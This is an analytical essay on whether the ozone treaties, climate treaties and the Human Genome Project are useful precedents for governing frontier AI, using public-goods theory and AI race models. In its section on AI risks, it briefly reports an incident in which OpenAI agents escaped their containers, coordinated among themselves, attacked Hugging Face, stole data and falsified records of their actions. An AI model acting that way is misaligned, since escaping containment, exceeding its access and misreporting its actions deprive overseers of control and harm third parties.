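# The Montreal Protocol, the Paris Agreement and the Human Genome Project as Precedents for Governing Frontier AI

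## Three cases of international cooperation and the question they raise for AI

Writers on artificial intelligence often cite the Montreal Protocol, the Paris Agreement and the Human Genome Project as precedents for international cooperation on AI. The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. The Paris Agreement is a 2015 treaty under which states publish their own plans for limiting climate change. The Human Genome Project was an international scientific effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, which ran from 1990 to 2003. The argument from these cases is that states have coordinated on shared risks before, so they can do so on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them.

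In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of the AI Safety Atlas textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) attribute Montreal's success to clear scientific agreement on the danger, available replacement technologies, and economic terms that poorer countries could accept. Drawing on this, they suggest that governments could run joint research on AI safety, compensate countries or companies disadvantaged by safety rules, and adapt monitoring methods from arms control and environmental treaties. They expect AI to be harder to govern because it moves faster than the climate problem, involves a wider range of actors, and has more immediate competitive consequences. They think it may therefore need new kinds of institutions.

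In an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lilian Coral turns instead to the genome project and calls it a "playbook". Coral thinks that comparing AI with nuclear weapons has encouraged states to hoard the technology, and wants universities, national laboratories and companies to develop it together. The essay's proposals include a publicly funded international programme led by the US, a meeting of governments and industry to agree rules for releasing large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and an open model for civic use. Coral concedes that the comparison is imperfect because AI, unlike the genome project, has no defined endpoint yet, and because many models are already in circulation, so any rules will come late.

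People differ widely in how much they infer from past international cooperation. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, infer a lot. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases, say that "we have governed global risks before", and conclude that we must now do the same for AI. *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, offers the Montreal Protocol as a reply to anyone who thinks global coordination on a technology is impossible. Scher (2025) claims the least. Presenting a draft treaty to halt AI development in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher cited Montreal among other precedents only to show that such things have "been done before to some extent",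 without suggesting that a treaty would be normal or easy.

Scher's modest version is much easier to defend, because a single real case refutes the claim that states never cooperate in this way. Whether they would do so for AI depends on how closely AI resembles the past cases, and judging that requires knowing what happened in them.

### The ozone treaties

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and eye damage. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that industry once used in refrigerators, foams, cleaning solvents and spray cans. *Europeans OK Pact to Limit Ozone-Destroying Chemicals*, a Los Angeles Times report from December 1988, described them as "practically indestructible". CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere,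 where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees the chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, releases it in a later reaction and can then repeat the process, so one chlorine atom can destroy a great deal of ozone. Over Antarctica, the loss each southern spring is so severe that scientists call it a hole. Kovac's *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* defines the hole as the area where ozone falls below 220 Dobson units, which corresponds to a layer of pure ozone about 2.2 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure.

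The first ozone treaty, *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, adopted on 22 March 1985, committed its parties to do research, observe the ozone layer and share data, but did not require them to cut ozone-depleting substances. EARTH Magazine's *September 16, 1987* reports that 28 countries backed it and that the scientific paper announcing the Antarctic hole appeared two months later. The Montreal Protocol followed on 16 September 1987. Its text, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required each party to hold its consumption of five CFCs to the 1986 level, then to 80 per cent of it from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. "Consumption" meant production plus imports minus exports, and producing countries had to limit production as well. The protocol came into force on 1 January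 1989. Three years later the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete end to CFC production in developed countries by 1996, according to EPA's *International Treaties and Cooperation*.

The Montreal Protocol's signature list shows that 24 states and the European Economic Community signed on the first day, and that there were 46 signatories when the list closed a year later. Popular retellings compress this history, as when the Center for Humane Technology's summary has all 198 UN member nations coming together in Montreal to sign. The Soviet Union signed in December 1987, and China and India did not sign. Signing is only a statement of intent, and a state becomes a party, with binding duties, when it ratifies the treaty or accedes to it. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, the two ozone treaties reached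 universal membership, then 196 parties, on 16 September 2009, the first treaties in the UN system to do so. The UN's register, *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone*, now lists 198 parties. As a model for AI, the Montreal Protocol is therefore a treaty that began with a couple of dozen governments and took 22 years to reach universal membership.

Few environmental treaties have worked as well as the Montreal Protocol. InforMEA's *Vienna Convention*, a page on the UN's treaty portal, reports that world consumption of the controlled substances has fallen by over 97 per cent. Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026), a Hungarian news report, cites a figure of 99 per cent from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. The ozone layer responds more slowly because the old chemicals linger in the atmosphere. WMO (2026) ranked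 the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons on 29 September, compared with an average peak of 50.1 million tons in 1990–2010. Natural swings in the atmosphere contribute to such year-to-year differences, as Infostart notes, so one mild season proves little and the longer trend is better evidence. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026), WMO dates the recovery from 2000, expects it to be complete within a few decades and credits the protocol.

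### The climate treaties

Carbon dioxide warms the planet by absorbing part of the heat that the sunlit ground gives off and sending some of it back down. The climate problem differs from the ozone problem because most of the excess carbon dioxide comes from burning coal, oil and gas, which still supply most of the world's energy, while CFCs were a small family of products with a few uses. In an essay on why nobody has simply copied Montreal for the climate, Florian Jehn observes that CFCs were one chemical among many for their makers, while a fossil fuel company without fossil fuels has almost nothing left. The political scientist Matthew Paterson makes a similar point about consumers in *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from GESDA, a Geneva science diplomacy foundation. He says that "nobody worried about having to use a different hairspray", whereas cutting emissions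 changes how people travel, heat their homes and eat.

Three treaties make up the climate regime. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 9 May 1992 set a general aim of stabilising greenhouse gases and, like the Vienna Convention, left binding limits for later. The Kyoto Protocol of 11 December 1997 set such limits, but only for developed countries, and the United States never ratified it. Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement of 12 December 2015, under which each writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, renews it every five years and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States has since left again, effective 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. The world emits more carbon dioxide now than it did in 1992. It is harder to determine how much more it would have emitted without these agreements, and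 opinions of Paris depend heavily on the answer.

### The Human Genome Project

A genome is the complete DNA of an organism. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as A, C, G and T, and the human genome has about three billion of them. Sequencing a genome means working out the order of these units. The machines of the 1990s could read only several hundred letters at a time, so laboratories cut the DNA into fragments, read each one, and used the overlaps to fit the pieces back together.

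The Human Genome Project started in 1990 under two US agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, and ran for 13 years. According to Coral, institutions in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China did the sequencing, and the US Congress spent $3.8 billion on the project between 1988 and 2003. No treaty bound the participants. The laboratories worked with public and charitable money and settled the rules for sharing data among themselves in the Bermuda Principles of 1996, though Coral credits governments with these. In 2003 they had an essentially complete human sequence, which anyone could use free of charge.

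These three cases are only loosely alike as examples of cooperation. The Montreal Protocol capped how much of certain chemicals a country could make and consume, and a party that exceeded its cap breached international law. Under the Paris Agreement, each party chooses its own target. The Human Genome Project placed no restraints on anyone. Its members built something they all wanted, and a country that stayed out did them no harm.

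Proposals for AI differ in the same way, which affects which precedent suits each one. Coral's open public model would be something to build, and the genome project is a fair precedent for it. The genome project is a poor precedent for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls for such a ban in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Miotti needs a case in which states gave up something valuable and stayed within the limit, and argues mainly from nuclear weapons. Of the three cases here, only Montreal fits that description and has a large measured result.

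### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI refers to the most advanced models at a given time, so a model that qualifies this year may be ordinary the next. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could name five CFCs in an annex. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in frontier AI, and private companies do most of the development.

Building a frontier model takes clever algorithms and a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run a model. Compute comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Scher estimates that one H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them needs as much power as a sizeable town. Proposals for AI treaties focus on compute because inspectors can find and count chips, while nobody knows how to do the same for algorithms.

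Four kinds of danger recur in the argument from precedent. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately does harm with a model, such as by getting its help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Grey and Segerie stress that AI may let one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts. Companies have acted on this risk. Miotti writes that in April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because of its skill at cyberattacks.

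AI can cause harm without anyone intending it. Grey and Segerie describe how OpenAI, while training its early language model GPT-2, reversed a plus and a minus sign in the formula that scored the model's output. Training then rewarded the model for writing fluent English that was as offensive as possible, and the researchers were asleep until it had finished.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not choose and that they cannot reliably stop it. An incident in 2026 provided some evidence of this risk. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the software containers meant to hold them. They set up a message board, planned an attack on Hugging Face, the largest public store of AI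 models, and took private data from it. They also falsified the records of their actions.

Racing makes the other dangers worse. If one company cuts its safety testing to release a model sooner, its rivals cut theirs to keep up. In Grey and Segerie's account, all of them end up with less testing than they would like and in much the same places in the race. In an essay quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly listed loss of control, misuse and economic disruption as dangers aggravated by a commercial race to the bottom.

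### What to ask of each precedent

There is political interest in acting on these risks. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed leaders' calls in September 2026 for pacing and coordination and asked for practical solutions to follow. Others doubt that any precedent of farsighted cooperation will help. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that lasting international regimes rarely come from foresight alone and usually follow a disaster, as nuclear safety rules followed Chernobyl and new banking rules followed the crash of 2008. They think rivalry between the United States and China makes binding rules at the frontier close to impossible for now. Trager also sees little hope of a binding treaty between the two countries on the pace of AI, and proposes an international standards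 body instead, using those in global finance as a precedent.

The Montreal Protocol fits the pattern of agreements following disasters better than its admirers tend to admit. Jehn credits the discovery of the ozone hole with creating the urgency that led to the protocol. But people could observe that damage and then repair it. Grey and Segerie point out that the worst outcomes from AI would leave nobody able to learn from them, so waiting for a disaster is a bad plan for the risks that worry people most.

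Admirers of the three cases usually credit the results to particular features, such as scientific consensus, cheap substitutes, trade restrictions, monitoring, public pledges or open data. Each feature raises three questions: what exactly it was, whether it caused the result or was merely present, and whether frontier AI has the conditions that the feature needed to work.

Trade restrictions show why answering one question does not settle the others. The Montreal Protocol required its parties to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, but this may not be what brought countries in. Frank Biermann, a governance scholar whom GESDA interviewed, says nobody yet knows whether the trade measures or the payments to developing countries did more. Even if the restriction worked for CFCs, it might not work elsewhere. Jehn notes that it relied on a narrow class of goods, while fossil carbon goes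 into almost everything countries trade. Advanced AI chips look more like CFCs in this respect because they come from a handful of factories, but a finished model is a file that anyone with a copy can send across a border in minutes.

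## What kind of collective problem each case posed

A treaty makes a difference only if it gets states to do something they would not have done anyway. Economists treat a healthy ozone layer, a stable climate and a freely available genome as public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who did not help provide them. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book of the same name, gives the two defining properties of public goods: if any country can enjoy the benefit, every country can, and one country's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Countries are therefore tempted to free ride, or benefit from others' restraint or effort without contributing. The strength of this temptation varies a good deal from one public good to another.

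### Five types of public good

The amount of a public good can be the sum of what everyone contributes, as economists used to assume, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) pointed out that it can also equal the smallest contribution or the largest one. For example, if each family on a low island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, everyone's protection from flooding depends on the lowest stretch.

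In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) applied this idea to states and identified five types. Limiting climate change depends on total effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. If Monaco did nothing, the total would barely change. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, because the virus can spread again from the last country that has it. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, because one capable state can do it for everyone.

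The other two types, mutual restraint and coordination, concern conduct more than effort. Barrett's chapter titles describe restraint as agreeing what states ought not to do, and coordination as agreeing what they ought to do. In a post on AI that applies the five types, the research group AI Impacts (2016) gives the non-use of nuclear weapons as an example of restraint and a shared standard for measuring time as an example of coordination. A time standard needs little enforcement once most states use it, because a state that keeps its own time mostly inconveniences itself. But a state that gives up a weapon may be worse off if its rival keeps one.

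In a weakest-link problem, nobody else can make up for a contributor who does too little, and that contributor suffers too. In a single-best-effort problem, everyone can wait for someone else to act. Free riding should therefore be mildest for weakest-link goods and worst for single-best-effort goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found this pattern in experiments where people contributed in turn.

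### Why ozone was easier than climate

Ozone and climate are both total-effort problems, so the type of problem alone cannot explain why cooperation on ozone went so much better. The difference lies in how much a state benefits from its own effort.

Suppose ten states can each cut a pollutant at a cost of 5, and each cut gives all ten states a benefit of 1. A state that cuts alone pays 5 and gets 1, so it loses 4. If all ten cut, each pays 5 and gets 10, so it gains 5. But once nine states have cut, the tenth gains 9 by doing nothing and only 5 by cutting. Cutting leaves a state 4 worse off whatever the others do, so if each state acts only in its own interest, none will cut and none will gain. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by defecting even though all would be better off if all cooperated.

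Now suppose a cut is worth 7 to the state that makes it and still 1 to each of the others. A state that acts alone gains 2, so it acts without any treaty. All ten cut, and each ends up with 11. A treaty that required these cuts would have universal membership and perfect compliance but would not produce any additional cuts.

On climate change, each state has little reason to act alone, because it pays the full cost of replacing its own fossil fuels while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Rich states had more reason to act alone on ozone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that doing so was worthwhile for some nations, including the United States, where the expected health benefits were large compared with the cost.

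Some governments acted alone. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, write that the United States banned inessential aerosols in March 1978, nine years before the protocol, and that Canada, Norway and Sweden did the same. Jehn attributes these early measures mainly to pressure from citizens worried about their health. A poorer country with few refrigerators and fast-growing demand for them had much less reason to act first.

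Uncertainty makes the climate problem harder still. In a later argument summarised by Jehn, Barrett says that if everyone knew exactly how much the world could emit before a catastrophe, a treaty could divide that amount among the states and take effect only if all of them joined. Each state would want to keep to its share as long as the others did, because a single defection would bring disaster on everyone, including the defector. When nobody knows the limit, each state can tell itself that the limit is high and its own extra emissions are safe, which puts the states back in a prisoner's dilemma.

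### Agreements that have to enforce themselves

Two companies can escape a prisoner's dilemma by signing a contract, because a court will punish whichever breaks it. No court can reliably punish a sovereign state, which may also decline to join a treaty or withdraw from it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked what treaties could achieve under these conditions. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

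FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published a worked example of the model with ten identical countries. Each country's net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total amount of pollution all ten countries cut, q is the country's own cut, w is what each unit cut anywhere is worth to it, and c sets how steeply its costs rise. With w at 10 and c at 0.25, a country acting alone cuts 40 units, the point at which cutting one more would cost it the 10 it gains. If all ten cooperated, each would also count the benefit to the other nine and cut 400 units.

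When only some countries sign, the members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, and the outsiders stay at 40.

| Countries in the agreement | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

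Members do better than they would with no agreement, but outsiders do better still. A third country gets 4,600 whether it joins the first two or stays out, and FAO assumes it joins. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so it does not join and the agreement stops at three members. Together they achieve about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

In this model, the only punishment for leaving is that the remaining members cut less, because they have one country fewer to benefit. They will do this because it is in their interest, but when there are many countries, the leaver loses less than it saves. Under some other assumptions Barrett tried about costs and benefits, nearly every country joins. With many countries, though, this happens only when full cooperation is hardly better than what they would do separately, so broad membership suggests that the treaty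 requires little of its members.

States that expect to meet again can deter cheating by threatening to punish it, but Barrett (2000) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the possibility of renegotiation weakens this threat. After someone cheats, the injured states are often better off striking a new deal than carrying out a punishment that hurts them too, and everyone knows this beforehand. Barrett concludes that full cooperation may be out of reach with three or more parties. He also finds that cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good, because the temptation to cheat is largest there and only a severe penalty would deter it.

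Barrett adds that even a treaty that includes every country can suffer from free riding, in which case all the members do too little. The Paris Agreement, which lets countries choose their own targets, looks a lot like this.

The model in the table leaves out trade restrictions and payments between members. The Montreal Protocol had both, and either can change whether a country benefits from joining.

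### Whether Montreal went beyond what states would have done anyway

Barrett (1994) concluded that the Montreal Protocol, with its many members, may not have added much to what states would have done without it. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested this on countries' cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s. If each state simply buys as much ozone protection as it wants, given what the others are doing, then in theory its cuts should rise almost linearly with national income, after accounting for differences in taste. Murdoch and Sandler found this pattern, and also found that political and civil freedom made a significant difference to the size of the cuts, and latitude a marginal one. They concluded that the cuts were consistent with each state acting for itself.

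This finding is weaker than it may sound, because states that had negotiated cuts according to their ability to pay could have produced much the same line.

The data may also be flawed. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that most of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps in the record, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to the UN Environment Programme. The estimation method appeared to create a link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the reported figures, the straight-line relationship disappeared.

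Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, defended their use of estimates from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, on the grounds that policymakers had these estimates at the time. They also argued that stockpiles could distort the UN figures, because big producers were likely to build up reserves of CFCs before switching their factories to substitutes. This is a reasonable defence of the institute's figures as a record of what governments believed. It does little to justify them if the link with income was built into the estimates, a charge that Murdoch and Sandler dispute.

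Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, instead asked what would have happened later without the protocol. They used figures for about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, when governments knew of the danger but had no binding treaty. A country's CFC production rose with income up to about $16,000 a head, in 1986 dollars, and then fell. Projecting this pattern forward, they estimated that world production in 2050 would have been 2.3 to 2.8 times its 1988 level, with more than three quarters of it coming from the poorest group of countries.

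In the same projection, the richest countries would have stopped producing CFCs by about 2020 without a treaty. The protocol and its later revisions made them stop by 1996. So the treaty may have ended production more than two decades earlier, even in the states that had the best reasons to act alone.

A sixty-year projection from thirteen years of data is fragile, and the data did not include China. The data also ended only three years after the discovery of the ozone hole, so the projection could hardly account for how much more worried governments became afterwards, and it probably overstates how much they would have gone on producing. Still, the poor countries would have had to give up CFCs at incomes far below those at which any country had done so by choice, and alarm about ozone is unlikely to have closed that whole gap.

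The years just before the treaty provide further evidence that unilateral action was no longer working. According to Auffhammer and colleagues, world production of the two main CFCs fell by about 3.5 per cent a year from 1974 to the end of 1982, then grew by about 6 per cent a year from 1983 to 1987, while governments were negotiating. They found that part of this growth was strategic. Producers expected a treaty to set limits as a percentage of past output, as it eventually did, so producing more beforehand would give them a higher limit. An AI treaty that capped each country's computing power at a share of its current level would give companies the same reason to build data centres during the talks.

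This evidence suggests that the protocol had a large effect on poorer countries and a smaller one on rich countries, mostly by making them act faster. The model of self-enforcing agreements describes the rich countries fairly well but fits the poorer ones badly. It leaves out payments and trade restrictions, which mattered most in the poorer countries.

### The genome as a single best effort

One complete human sequence is enough for everyone, so AI Impacts counts knowledge among the goods that depend on a single best effort. A second group that sequences the same genome can correct errors in the first version, but it does not double the benefit.

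A single organisation could plausibly have sequenced the whole human genome. In 1998 the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer and the geneticist Craig Venter announced a joint venture to do so. Smaglik reported in *Privatizing the Human Genome?* that they aimed to finish by 2001, when the public project was aiming for 2005. The United States could also have paid for a public sequence by itself.

Several parties wanted to sequence the human genome themselves because the work brought prestige and possibly patents, even though people free ride most on single-best-effort goods. The participants had to settle how to divide the costs and the credit, and who would own the result. Ownership mattered because a sequence that a company kept behind a paywall would not have been a public good. In 2000 the leaders of the public and private efforts shared the credit at a White House ceremony.

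Cheating was not much of a concern, because if one laboratory had dropped out, another could have taken over its part of the genome.

### AI as a race between two rivals

In the ozone case, nobody gained a lasting advantage by being the last to stop using CFCs. In AI, the gain from getting ahead may be very large, and part of it is a loss for rivals.

Suppose two rivals can each race to build more powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 5. Every racer also adds a chance p of a disaster in which each side loses 100, so each side's expected loss is 100p if one races and 200p if both do. Each side's expected payoff is then as follows.

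| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | −100p |
| **Race** | 10 − 100p | 5 − 200p |

If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice when 10 − 100p is more than 4, that is, when p is below 6 per cent. If the rival races, racing is better when 5 − 200p is more than −100p, that is, when p is below 5 per cent. So whatever the rival does, racing is better below 5 per cent and holding back is better above 6 per cent. Between 5 and 6 per cent, each side does better by doing the opposite of its rival.

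When p is 4 per cent, both sides race, and each can expect to lose 3. If both held back, each would gain 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and a treaty would help both sides. But if p is below half a per cent, both sides are better off racing than holding back, and neither would gain from a treaty. People outside the two countries may see it differently, since they would share in the disaster and might get little of the prize.

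These exact thresholds follow from the made-up payoffs. If the disaster meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, every threshold would be ten times lower. In the real world too, the same race can need a treaty, no treaty or only self-interest, depending on how dangerous it is.

Whether a government races also depends on how dangerous it believes frontier AI to be. A government that puts the risk of disaster (p) at 2 per cent will race whatever its rival does, while one that puts it at 10 per cent will hold back. If the two are rivals, the less worried one takes the lead. In the ozone case, by contrast, a government gained no power over the others by doubting the science.

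Published models of AI races use richer assumptions and reach broadly similar conclusions. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. A team can go faster by taking less care, and the chance of a disaster depends on how careful the winner was. More teams can make a disaster more likely, as can greater enmity, meaning how much a team minds if another team wins safely. The danger also grows when the teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to take less care. This finding counts against the expectation that openness calms a race, although it concerns openness about how advanced each team is, not about how careful it is being.

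*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, shows that the length of the race also matters. If someone can win quickly, developers who ignore safety tend to win, and society is worse off. Yet private and social interests conflict only for certain combinations of speed and risk, and in a long race strict rules can block risks that would have been worth taking. The same is true of the example above when p is below half a per cent.

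Having few leading states makes cooperation on AI easier in one respect. Barrett's argument about renegotiation applies when there are three or more parties, whereas two states that meet repeatedly can sustain full cooperation if each responds to how the other behaves. But there will be no later round in which to respond if the winner of the race gains a permanent lead or the disaster is bad enough.

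### Which type of problem AI is

People who disagree about AI treaties often disagree about which of Barrett's types of problem AI poses. Miotti, who proposes a ban on superintelligence, treats AI as a problem of mutual restraint. Coral's publicly funded open model is closer to a single best effort. So is AI safety research, because one group can discover a method and publish it for everyone. Trager's standards body addresses a coordination problem.

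Coordination would be the easiest of these to sustain, which is a reason to be careful about claiming that a problem is one of coordination. Barrett complained in 2000 that scholars who noticed that many international problems are coordination games had wrongly inferred that cooperation in general is not much of a challenge. A shared format for reporting safety tests may well sustain itself, as a time standard does. A rule requiring developers to test a model for six months before release would not, because each could gain by releasing sooner.

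The same difficulty limits what a single best effort can achieve. Publishing a safety method makes it available to all developers, but they still have a reason to skip it if it makes their models slower or more expensive.

AI could also be treated as a weakest-link problem. If one poorly controlled or guarded model could do worldwide harm, the world would be only as safe as its least careful developer. AI Impacts puts securing nuclear materials in this class, and a thief who wants a dangerous model likewise needs only the worst-guarded copy. This would make Montreal a less encouraging precedent. A small country that stayed outside the protocol did only a little extra damage to the ozone layer, so the treaty could still work during the 22 years it took to reach universal membership. An AI agreement that covered all developers but one might fail completely.

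Careful developers may, however, be able to protect everyone else, for instance by using stronger models to find and repair the software flaws that a reckless developer's model would exploit. The better such defences work, the more safety depends on the best effort rather than the worst. Their effectiveness probably varies by danger, since a software flaw can be repaired in days, while defending a population against a new virus takes much longer. There are also few weak links while only a few companies can build frontier models, but the number will grow as the cost of matching today's models falls.

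Weakest-link problems at least discourage free riding, because a state that lets its own standards slip cannot count on the others to make up for it. They also give careful states a selfish reason to help careless ones, as when rich countries pay for polio vaccination in poor ones. But while every government wants to avoid polio, an AI developer that thinks the danger is negligible, or that hopes to win the race, does not see its own carelessness as a problem, and an offer of help with safety will not change its mind.

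## Agreement on the science before and after the treaties

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, about six months before scientists established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. This timing fits badly with the many accounts that credit the protocol to settled science because a government has no reason to give something up to avoid a danger it does not believe in. Grey and Segerie, for example, name clear scientific agreement on the danger among the reasons for the protocol's success.

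### What scientists knew when governments signed

In 1973, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan were studying NASA rocket emissions when they worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone for decades. They knew of hardly any chlorine there, so the finding seemed to matter little. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as a likely source of much more chlorine because, unlike most gases, CFCs neither break down in the lower atmosphere nor wash out in rain.

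The theory was still unproven when talks on a treaty began in late 1986. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Richard Benedick (2005), who had been the chief US negotiator, told a US Senate committee that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. The models predicted none for at least another twenty years at existing emission levels, and their predictions changed each time scientists refined them. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease.

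In 1985 a British team reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. The team had hesitated to publish such an extraordinary result. American and Japanese satellites had passed over the hole, but no one was alerted because their computers automatically discarded readings far below the range the models predicted. Since the models had not predicted the hole, most scientists at first treated it as an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

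While negotiators were finishing the text in Montreal, an expedition was flying a converted spy plane over Antarctica to test explanations for the ozone hole. Its first results, released about two weeks after the signing, showed high chlorine levels and the worst ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international review, the Ozone Trends Panel, confirmed that CFCs and halons (related compounds containing bromine) were responsible. In an earlier article, Benedick called the proof about the hole the "smoking gun". The panel also found that ozone had thinned slightly over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986.

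IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* gives the usual account, that the discovery of the ozone hole spurred governments to agree to the protocol. That may well be true, since people can be frightened by something they cannot yet explain. But proof of what caused the hole came after the protocol, so it can only have influenced later decisions. It showed that the models behind the treaty had underestimated the damage, and that holding chlorine at its existing level would make the hole permanent. Governments then replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out.

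Benedick had some reason to stress the uncertainty, because a treaty made on thin evidence reflects well on those who negotiated it. But the same testimony also describes considerable agreement. About 150 scientists of various nationalities had spent more than a year on a joint assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, and Benedick calls an accepted common body of data the prerequisite for a political solution. Negotiators did not have proof of harm, but they seem to have agreed fairly well on what scientists knew and how unsure the scientists were.

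American law did not require such proof. In 1977 Congress had authorised the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. Under a stricter standard, the United States might have had to wait until 1988.

### Experts and interests

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) credits an epistemic community with persuading governments to act on incomplete evidence. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a view of what governments should do. The ozone community consisted of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, Haas found that they affected the timing and strictness of CFC rules, sometimes by persuading individuals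 and sometimes by taking over decision-making channels.

One objection is that governments read the same science and took opposite sides, largely according to what their chemical companies stood to lose. Benedick says the European Community based its position on data from a few large producers, and that the Americans once found an official European instruction written on the letterhead of the French company Atochem. In 1985 the British government, which opposed strict controls, stopped paying for the Antarctic mission that had found the ozone hole, and the American chemical manufacturers' association paid for it instead.

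But a government can only work out its interests if it has some idea of the danger. The expected health benefits that made action worthwhile for the United States were rough estimates by scientists. In one set of projections cited by Haas, the harm to public health was 90 per cent higher if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent. Haas argues that the experts did not have to win over every government, because by influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, they changed the situation everyone else faced. This is plausible, although DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its position.

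Climate change is harder to reconcile with the view that scientific agreement produces treaties. *Ozone and climate scientific consensus and leadership* (2006), by the sociologist Reiner Grundmann, points out that governments agreed to ambitious ozone rules while the science was uncertain, but to much more modest climate rules despite a large scientific consensus. Grundmann thinks pressure from leading countries and a public expectation of action were crucial. In a later article, he adds that scientists had studied carbon dioxide and the climate for many decades, whereas ozone science developed late.

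Two cases are too few to explain why the outcomes differed, especially since fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs. But they do show that governments can act before they have proof, and can do little despite a strong scientific consensus.

### The panels that advise the two treaties

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to review their controls against the latest evidence at least every four years, and three standing panels supply that evidence. The first assesses the state of the ozone layer. The second studies how extra ultraviolet light affects health, crops and materials. The third judges which substitutes work and what they cost. It includes many engineers from the industries concerned, so diplomats who are told that a ban is impossible can ask people who have tried the alternatives.

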